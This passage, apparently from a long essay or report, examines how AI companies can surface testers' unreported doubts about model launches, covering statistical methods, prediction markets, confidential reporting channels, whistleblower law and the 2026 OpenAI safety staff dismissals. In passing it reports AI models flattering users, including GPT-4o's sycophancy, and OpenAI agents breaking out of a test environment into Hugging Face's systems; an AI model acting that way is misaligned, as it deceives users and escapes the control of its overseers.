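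The 20 percent figure is the share of awkward faults reported by at least one of the ten people who met each fault, so it should not be used as r in the earlier formula. If testers act independently, the individual reporting rate is only about 2 percent for the awkward faults and 15 percent for the neutral ones. A manager who used 20 percent would think that silence had reduced the probability of an awkward fault to about 11 percent.

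Ten faults of each kind is a small sample. If awkwardness made no difference, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 2 percent of the time, so the difference is probably real. But the true share of awkward faults that somebody reports could be from about 3 to 56 percent. Even if it were 56 percent, there would still be a 31 percent probability that an awkward fault exists when nobody reports one.

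The uncertainty is worse if the company wants to count the real faults. Suppose its testers also report six awkward faults that nobody planted. If they report a fifth of such faults, the model has about 30. If the reporting rate can be anywhere in the range of 3 to 56 percent, the model could have anywhere from 11 to more than 200.

A low count doesn't prove that testers were afraid. Some may not have read to the end of the answer, and others may have taken the praise for a joke. Interviews based on the logs, like those in a review of a failed launch, can help tell these cases apart.

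Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, Walia and Carver (2008) similarly argue that methods for estimating how many defects remain in software documents must be tested on natural defects before real projects rely on them. Earlier tests had used documents with a known number of defects. A planted sentence about kettles is easier to spot than a slight political slant across fifty answers, so testers will probably report the slant even less often than the planted faults.

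The company should tell testers in advance that some versions contain planted faults, without saying which, and promise not to score individuals. Otherwise it will look as if it planted political remarks to see who would complain. The announcement may make testers more candid than usual, because someone who thinks an offensive answer could be a plant can report it without accusing a colleague. If so, the measured reporting rate will be higher than the rate in rounds without planted faults, but the added candor is also a good reason to keep planting them. Somebody outside the launch team should keep a list of the planted faults and check that engineers have removed them all before release.

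### Comparing two reporting channels

A company that doesn't want to plant faults can compare the reports from two channels. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose a biologist catches 20 fish, marks them and lets them go. Later she catches 15, and 10 have marks. Since two-thirds of the second catch are marked, the 20 marked fish are probably about two-thirds of the population, so there are about 30 fish in total.

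Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. A company could treat its named and anonymous reporting channels as the two catches. If testers report 20 different defects under their names and 15 anonymously, and 10 defects appear in both lists, the estimate is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

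Together, the lists contain 25 different defects, so about five remain unreported. The calculation assumes that all defects are equally likely to appear in a given channel, and that appearing in one channel doesn't affect a defect's chance of appearing in the other.

Awkward defects can violate the first assumption. Suppose the model has 60 defects, of which 20 are ordinary and 40 awkward. The named channel picks up 90 percent of the ordinary ones and 5 percent of the awkward ones, for a total of 20. The anonymous channel picks up 55 percent of the ordinary ones and 10 percent of the awkward ones, for a total of 15. About 10 defects appear in both, nearly all of them ordinary. The company again estimates 30 defects, half the true number, because both channels miss most of the awkward ones.

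The estimate can also be too high. If testers report ordinary defects through the named channel and save the anonymous one for awkward defects, the two lists will hardly overlap. With only three defects in common, the formula gives an estimate of 100. Estimating ordinary and awkward defects separately would avoid this, but there may be too few reports of awkward defects to do so. In the example with 60 defects, the two channels would receive two and four such reports, probably with none in common, and the formula would then divide by zero.

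In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) recommend giving a range instead of a single number. For the lists of 20 and 15, a standard approximation gives a range from the 25 known defects to about 36. That range accounts only for chance, so it would not include the true total of 60.

Two catches are also very few. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, studied the smallest possible case, in which the estimate helps a project decide whether to inspect a document again. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Two channels used by many people aren't quite the same as two inspectors, but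 the result is a good reason to read an estimate of 30 as "probably at least 30", and not to take a low estimate as reassurance about awkward defects.

### Asking people directly

Some doubts never become defect reports. A tester may think a model needs another month but be unable to point to a particular bad answer, and the company can learn of the doubt only by asking the tester.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort a survey answer because of its sensitivity only if four conditions hold:

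- They have somebody in mind whose reaction matters, who may be themselves.
- They think this person could learn or guess their answer.
- They think they know which answer the person prefers.
- They expect a different answer to cost them or others something.

A tester who hides their view on whether a launch should wait is probably hiding it from the director who announced the date. A poll can make the tester's answer hard to trace, though it can't change what the director wants.

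The simplest way to measure what testers think but do not report is an anonymous poll. To find out how much difference anonymity makes, a company could give a named form to 100 randomly chosen employees and an anonymous one to another 100. If 12 people on the named form say the launch should wait and 30 on the anonymous form do, the gap is 18 points, give or take about 11. This probably underestimates how much people hold back, because some won't believe that the second form is anonymous. Giving both forms to the same people would work less well, since they may repeat their first answer to be consistent.

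Many staff surveys ask for too much personal information to be used this way. The *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how Anthropic's staff use its AI model, asks for the respondent's name, team and start date. Anthropic used it to survey 132 engineers and researchers. Asking for names does little harm when the question is how somebody uses a tool, but the same form would be a poor way to ask whether the chief executive's favourite feature works. Removing the name wouldn't be enough in a small team, where a start date can identify a person.

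The number of respondents matters too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 respondents agree, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. Respondents may also be able to guess which answer would make the release easier. This doesn't mean that anybody at Anthropic changed an answer for that reason, but a company that relies so heavily on a survey should make it as easy as possible to answer honestly.

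A poll can also ask people to estimate what their colleagues think. A tester doesn't have to reveal her own view to write that about a third of the team wants to wait, and her estimate may draw on private conversations that nobody reported. But people's estimates also depend on their own opinions, and ten people may all count the same doubter because they heard about him at lunch.

These guesses are most useful when compared with an anonymous poll. If 30 percent of staff say in the poll that they want to wait and the average guess is 10 percent, many doubters probably think they are nearly alone, a case of pluralistic ignorance. If only 10 percent say they want to wait and the average guess is 35 percent, either staff overestimate the dissent around them or some are still hiding their own.

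### Adding chance to the answer

People who don't trust an anonymous form may trust a method in which their answer proves nothing about them. Warner proposed one, randomised response, in 1965. As *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) describes it, each person privately spins a spinner that picks one of two opposite questions, then answers truthfully without revealing which question it was.

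In a test team, the spinner could point to "Should the launch wait?" three times in four, and otherwise to "Should the launch go ahead?" A "yes" could then come from somebody on either side. If p is the chance of the first question and π the share of people who want to wait, the expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π),

and solving for π gives the estimate

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

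If p = 0.75 and 20 percent of people want to wait, about 35 percent will say "yes". The company subtracts 25 points from that and divides by 0.5 to get back to 20 percent.

The spinner makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[λ(1 − λ) / n] / (2p − 1),

where n is the number of people. For 100 people it is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. A company that got an estimate of 20 percent could therefore say only that the true figure was probably between 1 and 39 percent. It would need about 570 people to match the precision of a direct question to 100.

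A higher p makes the result more precise but protects people less. The table shows the trade-off for 100 people when 20 percent want to wait.

| Chance of the question "Should the launch wait?" | Standard error | Chance that somebody who says "yes" wants to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 points | 27% |
| 75% | 9.5 points | 43% |
| 90% | 5.5 points | 69% |
| 100% (direct question) | 4 points | 100% |

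*Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques* describes a variant that replaces the opposite question with a harmless one, such as whether a coin landed heads. If people answer the real question three times in four and otherwise report a coin flip, the standard error falls to about 6 points, but somebody who says "yes" now has a 64 percent chance of wanting to wait. Warner's spinner gives exactly the same precision and protection if it points to the first question 87.5 percent of the time, though the coin may be easier to explain.

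Both versions fail if people ignore the instructions. If 15 percent of staff say "no" whatever the spinner shows, because "no" feels safer, the estimate falls from 20 percent to less than 10. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen, 2019) extends the method to numerical answers and argues that running it on a computer may have practical advantages. But staff may suspect that their employer's software records which question they got, so dice they bring from home would be more convincing.

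### Hiding the answer in a list

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A company could give half its staff, chosen at random, a list of harmless statements, such as "I tested the voice mode this week" and "I tried the model in a second language". The other half would get the same list plus "I think the launch should wait". If the first group counts 1.7 true statements on average and the second counts 1.9, about 20 percent of staff think the launch should wait.

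Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The share who said directly that they had received money from a party or politician was close to the list experiment's estimate. But the experiment's estimate of the share whose vote the money had influenced was clearly higher than the share who admitted it directly. Testers may similarly be willing to say they saw an odd answer but reluctant to say it changed their mind about the launch, so it is worth asking about both.

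List experiments are very imprecise, because only half the people see the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

[π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1),

where N is the number of people, V is the variance of the harmless count and C is its covariance with the sensitive answer. They found average values of about 0.75 for V and 0.025 for C in earlier studies. With those values and a true rate of 20 percent, the standard errors of the three methods compare as follows. The largest group is the size of a real staff survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, which compared how Anthropic's staff and American adults expect AI to develop. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number of staff at 1,334.

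| Method | 10 people | 100 people | 1,334 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 13 points | 4 points | 1.1 points |
| Randomised response (75%) | 30 points | 9.5 points | 2.6 points |
| List experiment | 60 points | 18 points | 4.9 points |

With ten people, a list experiment is useless. With 100, a direct question is usually more accurate unless nearly all the doubters lie. If 20 of the 100 want to wait and only 10 admit it, the direct question is off by 10 points, while the list experiment is typically off by 18. A large company can use these methods across its whole workforce, but it can't use them to find out which team is hiding something.

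Companies can halve the variance of the estimate by giving every tester two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them. Well-chosen harmless statements reduce it by about as much. Some should apply to most people and some to few, because a tester for whom all five statements are true reveals that the sensitive one is true of her by answering "five".

### How much people usually hide

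Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. The results typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, although the researchers who ran the experiments, or their reviewers, had evidently thought misreporting was a serious problem. When researchers expected people to hide something, direct questions gave estimates averaging 3.5 points lower than the lists did, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. When researchers expected people to exaggerate, the average exaggeration was about 12 points. There was almost no sign that people hid prejudice about race, religion or sexual orientation.

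The largest average gap was in support for authoritarian regimes, which people overstated by about 14 points. This is probably the closest parallel to a model launch, since respondents know which answer those in power want and fear the consequences of giving another. But a director can't imprison an engineer, and an engineer can change jobs more easily than a citizen can change governments. So the 14-point figure shows that a large gap is possible, but it is a poor estimate of the gap at any particular company.

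The review has other limits. Blair and colleagues seldom knew the true figures, so they could only compare one method with another. They found that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. They conclude that average distortions of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most subjects, but the distortion in a particular setting could be much larger. Most of these surveys weren't run by the respondent's employer.

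For most companies, an ordinary anonymous poll is the sensible place to start. Blair and colleagues note that secret ballots and forms that people fill in alone can reduce distortion without adding noise. These methods work best when people mainly fear the interviewer or a bystander. If testers fear that the company will trace their answers later, someone they trust has to hold the forms.

### Letting employees bet

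An internal prediction market rewards people for being right, which a poll does not. Employees use play money to trade contracts that pay out if something happens, such as a project finishing on time. If a contract that pays 100 points trades at 80, the implied probability is about 80 percent. An employee who thinks the real chance is 50 percent can sell the contract for an expected profit of 30 points, without having to criticise the project in a meeting.

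Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at companies including Google and Ford. From 2005 to 2007, 1,465 Google employees traded on questions such as whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, with $10,000 in prizes each quarter. The markets predicted demand for Google's products better than the ranges in-house experts had drawn up. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25 percent lower than the expert's. With only 78 forecasts to compare, a difference that large had about a 10 percent chance of arising by luck.

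An episode at Google shows how a market can bring out an awkward opinion. The company had failed for six quarters to hire an executive for an important new project, and traders thought it would fail again. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management then changed its plans for the role and filled it that quarter.

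But Google's traders were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that contracts on good outcomes of this kind were overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points, other things being equal. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than other traders to bet on its success. Some may have been trying to impress management by looking loyal, since they could lose only play money.

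The traders may also have believed what their bets implied. They became more optimistic just after Google's share price rose, which looks more like a change of mood than a plan to deceive managers. Newly hired employees were especially optimistic. The optimistic bias faded as the market went on, partly because experienced traders bet against it. A test team that opens a market two weeks before a launch won't have time for this correction.

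For a model launch, a company could let staff bet on whether it will withdraw the update within 30 days, or whether outside testers will confirm a political slant. The question needs an answer that somebody can check later, so "Will at least 5 percent of user complaints mention flattery?" might work, but "Is the tone creepy?" won't. Managers also decide whether to withdraw an update, so if they keep a bad model in place, the employees who recognised the fault lose their bets.

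Managers may not want to know what their staff think. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz describes similar difficulties at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where he showed a vice president some forecasts of safety measures. The vice president said the forecasts would help divisions share information, which was the opposite of what his own division wanted.

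Schwarz later launched a second market at Google, which about 15,000 employees had used by late 2022. That year the market held a contest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. When ChatGPT appeared six months into the contest, the employees closest to this work were much less surprised than management. Schwarz doesn't blame fear for the difference. The contest had asked about Google's own progress, but executives most needed to know what Microsoft and OpenAI would do. Before opening a market, a company should therefore ask the people responsible for the launch which forecast would make them delay it. If they can't name one, the market is unlikely to change their decision.

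## Building a reporting channel that testers will use

An anonymous poll can show that 30 percent of staff want to delay a launch, but to fix a problem, engineers need the prompt, the model's answer and an explanation of what is wrong with it. Those details often reveal who sent them. A company that wants such reports has to decide whether testers stay anonymous, who reads their reports, what protection they get, how to ask them follow-up questions and what their colleagues learn about the outcome.

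### Anonymous or confidential

The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and tells nobody else, while the author of an anonymous report is unknown even to the recipient. Anonymity often fails in model testing, though it sounds safer because a recipient can't leak a name they don't know.

Suppose six people have a test build, and the launch team receives an unsigned complaint that the model mocks religious users. The team won't think all six equally likely to have written it. If one tester has complained about the model's tone before, and the team thinks she is five times as likely to be the author as each of the others, it will put the chance that she wrote it at 50 percent (5 in 10). She may suffer for the complaint even if a colleague wrote it.

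The logs can reveal who wrote an unsigned report. If a tester pastes her prompt into the form, anyone with access to the logs can search for it and find her account. Other details, such as language and topic, only reduce the number of possible authors. Of 200 testers, perhaps 12 tried the model in Turkish, and three of those asked about medicine.

If a prompt could be traced to the tester who wrote it, the best remedy is to have someone rewrite it before the launch team sees it. Say a tester asked for a toast for her sister's wedding in Izmir, and the assistant added a paragraph on marriage as an oppressive institution. The person handling the report could ask for a toast to a colleague's silver anniversary instead, run that prompt 20 times and count how many answers include a similar lecture. Even if only 10 percent of answers do, there is an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one. The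 launch team then gets a prompt that reproduces the problem and a rough failure rate, without seeing the tester's own words.

A determined manager could still have an AI model search the logs for similar conversations. The company should restrict who can see the testers' names in the logs, and keep a record of every search. If the fault is still there in a later build that 200 people have, it also helps to reproduce it on that build.

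The person handling the reports could forward them in a batch every Friday, which hides when each one was submitted, and mix in faults found by reading a random sample of test conversations. If a batch has three faults from testers and nine from the sample, any one item has a 25 percent chance of having come from a tester. The company should announce that it does this, so that managers know they can't reliably tell which faults testers reported. Batching can delay a report by up to a week, which is a long time just before a launch, so a tester should be able to agree to have an urgent report sent at once.

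Someone has to read the original report, so a confidential channel usually protects testers better than an anonymous form that goes to the launch team. Some testers won't trust anyone with their name, and the company can let them write to the same person anonymously.

### Who receives the report

Whoever receives testers' reports shouldn't work on the launch or answer to anyone who does. A compliance department doesn't work on the launch, but it may answer to a chief executive who wants it to go ahead. An outside firm is more independent, but it needs enough skill to reproduce a fault and access to the unreleased model, which many companies will hesitate to give.

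For fifty years, American aviation has relied on an outside recipient for safety reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power over licences, took over collecting the reports. The programme is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

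A pilot who reports an incident to NASA puts her name and telephone number on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may call her to clarify what happened. Then they remove the strip, return it to her with a date stamp as proof that she filed, and delete any other details that could identify her. The report is confidential while the analysts may need to ask questions, and anonymous after that. However, NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached.

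In return, the FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for an inadvertent violation if she reported it within ten days, it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years. It can still put the violation on her record. NASA publishes what it learns in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter called *Callback*, and alerts the people who can fix a specific hazard, such as a confusing chart.

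An AI company could copy most of NASA's reporting system. An outside recipient would take the tester's name, ask questions for a few days, reproduce the fault, send the tester a dated receipt and delete the name. The recipient couldn't order anyone to retrain a model, just as NASA can't order anyone to redraw a chart, so it would send a rewritten report of the fault to a named executive who has to answer it.

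The immunity is harder to copy, because pilots mostly report their own slips and so benefit from it, while a tester usually reports somebody else's work and gets nothing for it. A close equivalent would cover testers who wrote the faulty system prompt themselves, or who broke a testing rule when they found the fault. Neither would count against them in a performance review if they reported the fault within, say, ten days.

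Aviation's size also helps keep reporters anonymous. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so a story about a misread chart could have come from any of thousands of pilots, whereas a test team of six needs the rewriting and batching to keep reporters anonymous. NASA warns that because its reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a hazard is, and the same is true of any channel like this one.

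### What protection to promise

Most companies promise not to retaliate, so what the promise covers matters more than whether it exists. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) defines retaliation to include dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating somebody. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The exclusion is reasonable, because filing a complaint shouldn't shield an engineer from the consequences of poor work, but a resentful manager would most likely retaliate through a poor review.

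For some kinds of complaint, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask about retaliation. A review or promotion decision could easily come later than that. An outside recipient could check again after the next review by comparing the tester's rating with earlier ones, but it would have to keep her name, which could then leak. A dated receipt for her report is a fair compromise, because she can keep it herself and show it if her rating drops.

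The promise should also cover testers who believed what they reported, even if they were wrong. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, and excludes only reports that the author knows to be false or misleading. A tester who reports that the model gives answers that demean Catholics would keep her protection even if it turned out that she had seen two unrepresentative answers.

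A company's promise of protection may be hard to enforce in court. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that internal policies don't usually create enforceable rights, and that most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally made up over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people tell their employer first and so would make up most of the cases even if the two routes were equally risky.

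### Follow-up questions and published outcomes

Hotline software can let a company question a reporter it can't identify. Typically the reporter gets a random password and logs in later to read messages and reply. OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line allows this, and OpenAI tells staff that it can't access the metadata that would identify them. Testers would still be safer using their own phones, since an employer can often see what a work laptop connects to.

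Follow-up questions can also reveal who filed a report. Asking which build the tester had may narrow the pool from 200 people to six, and asking for the whole conversation narrows it to one. Whoever handles the report should try to reproduce the fault first and ask only for what is missing. If only the recipient would see the answer, it's worth telling the tester so.

A private reply satisfies the person who filed the report but doesn't show other testers that reporting works. NASA's newsletter reaches pilots who have never filed a report. A test team could similarly keep a page that lists each fault in its rewritten form, whether the company will fix it, and who made that decision and why. An entry might begin, "The assistant adds political remarks to wedding toasts in about one answer in ten. Fix due 14 March."

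### What corporate hotlines achieve

The largest study of hotlines is Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained more than a million internal reports from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies, and compared how much employees at American public companies used their hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

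So a busy hotline isn't a sign of a bad company, much as high error counts weren't a sign of bad leadership on Edmondson's hospital wards. It's harder to say whether the hotline itself prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may have both more candid staff and fewer scandals. Most hotline reports are also about colleagues' behaviour, such as harassment or false expense claims, and probably few were about anything like a chatbot's tone.

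In NAVEX's yearly figures, investigators typically confirm about a third of anonymous reports and close to half of named ones. Part of the gap probably exists because many anonymous reporters never log in again to answer investigators' questions. Investigators may also take anonymous reports less seriously. In Hunton and Rose (2011), members of corporate audit committees found an allegation less credible, and would have spent less on investigating it, when it was anonymous.

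James Detert and Ethan Burris object to anonymous channels altogether in *Can Your Employees Really Speak Freely?* (2016). They argue that employers who offer anonymity are telling staff that it is dangerous to speak openly. Managers may also try to identify the author of a complaint, and a vague anonymous complaint is hard to act on.

Being able to follow up with the tester matters less for reports about a model than for most workplace complaints. An investigator who reads that a director bullies people needs to know who saw it and when, but an engineer who reads that the model mocks religious users can run fifty prompts to check. Once the engineer has reproduced the fault, the tester's credibility no longer matters. A judgement such as "the model needs another month" can't be checked this way, so the reader does want to know who made it.

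Whether anonymity helps depends on what testers would have done without it, which can't be learned by comparing confirmation rates. If they would have sent the same reports under their names, anonymity makes those reports worse. If they would have sent nothing, then 100 anonymous reports reveal about 33 real problems that the company would have missed, though it also has to check 67 reports that aren't confirmed.

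The most serious objection is that an anonymous channel signals that speaking openly is risky. A company that announces one the day after a dispute over a launch may well frighten people who weren't worried before. But testers who have seen a manager react badly to criticism already know that candour is risky, and removing the channel wouldn't reassure them. A company can reduce the problem by treating open discussion as the normal route and the protected channel as a backup. It could also measure the problem by opening the channel to a randomly chosen half of its teams and seeing whether named reports decline in those teams.

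### What AI companies offer their staff

OpenAI has the most detailed public policy. It wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which has run since April 2024. The policy's examples of safety concerns include "unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm" and gaps in red teaming or launch processes. Many politically awkward defects would fit one of these examples.

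The review that follows is less promising for such defects. Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but OpenAI doesn't treat this review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. The reviewers can take the matter to senior leadership or the board's safety committee, or conclude that it is a business or policy decision that the proper people have already made.

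For example, the policy would have allowed two responses to a complaint about GPT-4o's flattery. The decision-makers had heard that the model felt off and launched it anyway, so a reviewer could have closed the complaint because the right people had decided. A stricter reviewer would have asked whether those people had enough information, since no launch test measured sycophancy.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. For safety concerns, it promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended but sets no deadline, so a tester worried about a launch in ten days might not hear back in time. When it published the policy, OpenAI also noted that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

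Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three routes: an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. According to AIWI, the anonymous channel runs on NAVEX's software, and Anthropic has published the rules for it but not its policies on other kinds of misconduct. A tester who finds the model preachy could use the forum, but Anthropic doesn't describe the forum as anonymous.

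In its public code of conduct, Google asks staff to report suspected breaches of the code or company policy to a manager, human resources or an ethics helpline, and forbids retaliation. Google ends the code by urging staff to speak up about anything they think isn't right. The code also covers Google DeepMind, but most of it deals with matters such as bribery and conflicts of interest, so an engineer with doubts about a model's pictures might not think to look there.

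Outsiders know less about other developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI answered that it had a whistleblowing policy but didn't publish it, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

### What the law requires

California has the most specific law. SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. It must also notify staff of their rights each year. The company needs a way to send the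 monthly updates to an anonymous reporter, so in practice the channel has to be a two-way anonymous mailbox.

The channel under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is for reporting breaches of the Act and specific, substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a particular kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

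The Act's own protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An accountant who tries the assistant for two hours in a dogfooding round probably doesn't qualify. But other employees can now report a developer to the authorities for breaking its published safety framework or making seriously misleading statements about it. LawAI calls the whistleblower rules only a partial success.

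Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. The whistleblower rules for testers in those states may differ from SB 53's.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants. People can report to a public authority without telling their employer first. Each member state decides whether employers have to accept anonymous reports.

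The AI Act's voluntary code of practice for advanced models lists yearly reminders about the whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). The code also requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. If a company skipped that assessment, a European tester who thought its flattering model was manipulating vulnerable users might therefore have a case.

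The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version. All three were still proposals in August, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) compared them in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Anyone advising staff should check whether the final defence bill keeps the amendment.

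*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. All three were still proposals in early December. None would override stronger state laws, so any stronger protections in SB 53 would remain.

Grassley's bill would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues think this matters because many of the most serious AI risks aren't illegal yet. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint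 about ordinary whistleblower laws in a 2024 open letter.

### Defects that are embarrassing but lawful

Even Grassley's bill, the strongest of the whistleblower proposals, would do little to protect reports of most politically awkward defects, such as Gemini's drawing of a female pope, which put nobody's life in danger. The table compares four faults, assuming the company has broken no law or published commitment. It shows whether a report would be legally protected under SB 53 and the bill, and whether the fault seems to fit the description of a safety concern in OpenAI's policy.

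| Fault | SB 53 | Grassley's bill | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps somebody make a biological weapon | Yes, for staff who work on such risks | Yes | Yes |
| The model flatters users who are losing touch with reality | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| The model gives Vikings the wrong ethnicity | No | No | Possibly, as a biased output |
| The chief executive's favourite feature bores everyone | No | No | No |

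Legislators have good reasons to stop where they do. A court can't sensibly decide whether a manager was wrong to ignore a complaint about dull jokes, and a company that had to treat every matter of taste as a protected disclosure would struggle to manage its staff. But a tester is much more likely to come across the kind of problem in the last row of the table than the kind in the first, and she may be just as nervous about reporting it.

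Companies can fill this gap themselves by widening what the confidential channel accepts. The instructions could invite reports of any behaviour a tester thinks users would object to, including behaviour that follows company policy or that a senior person asked for. They should also state which reports the law protects and which are protected only by the company's promise, because a tester who reads "no retaliation" may assume a court would enforce it.

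A wider channel will attract trivial complaints, so the recipient needs permission to sort them quickly. Ordinary bugs don't need protection and can go straight to the public tracker. For any other report, the recipient could ask the tester, "Would you have filed this under your own name?" If not, the report belongs in the protected channel, even if the fault is small.

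## Checking whether staff believe it is safe to report

A tester can't check a company's promise of confidentiality without risking a report herself, and the law protects few of the awkward reports she might make. But she can look at what happened to colleagues who spoke up. If one of them has just lost his job, she will want to know why, and a well-written policy is unlikely to reassure her until she finds out. OpenAI's staff were in roughly this position in October 2026.

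### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of that month, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. When the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

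A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied publicly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. In the letter and in posts on X, each of them described what OpenAI had told them and why they disputed it.

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
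| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

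Balesni called the reasons a pretext. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader also strongly endorsed the three researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside auditors, keep models easy to monitor, and let staff discuss safety openly inside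 and outside the company.

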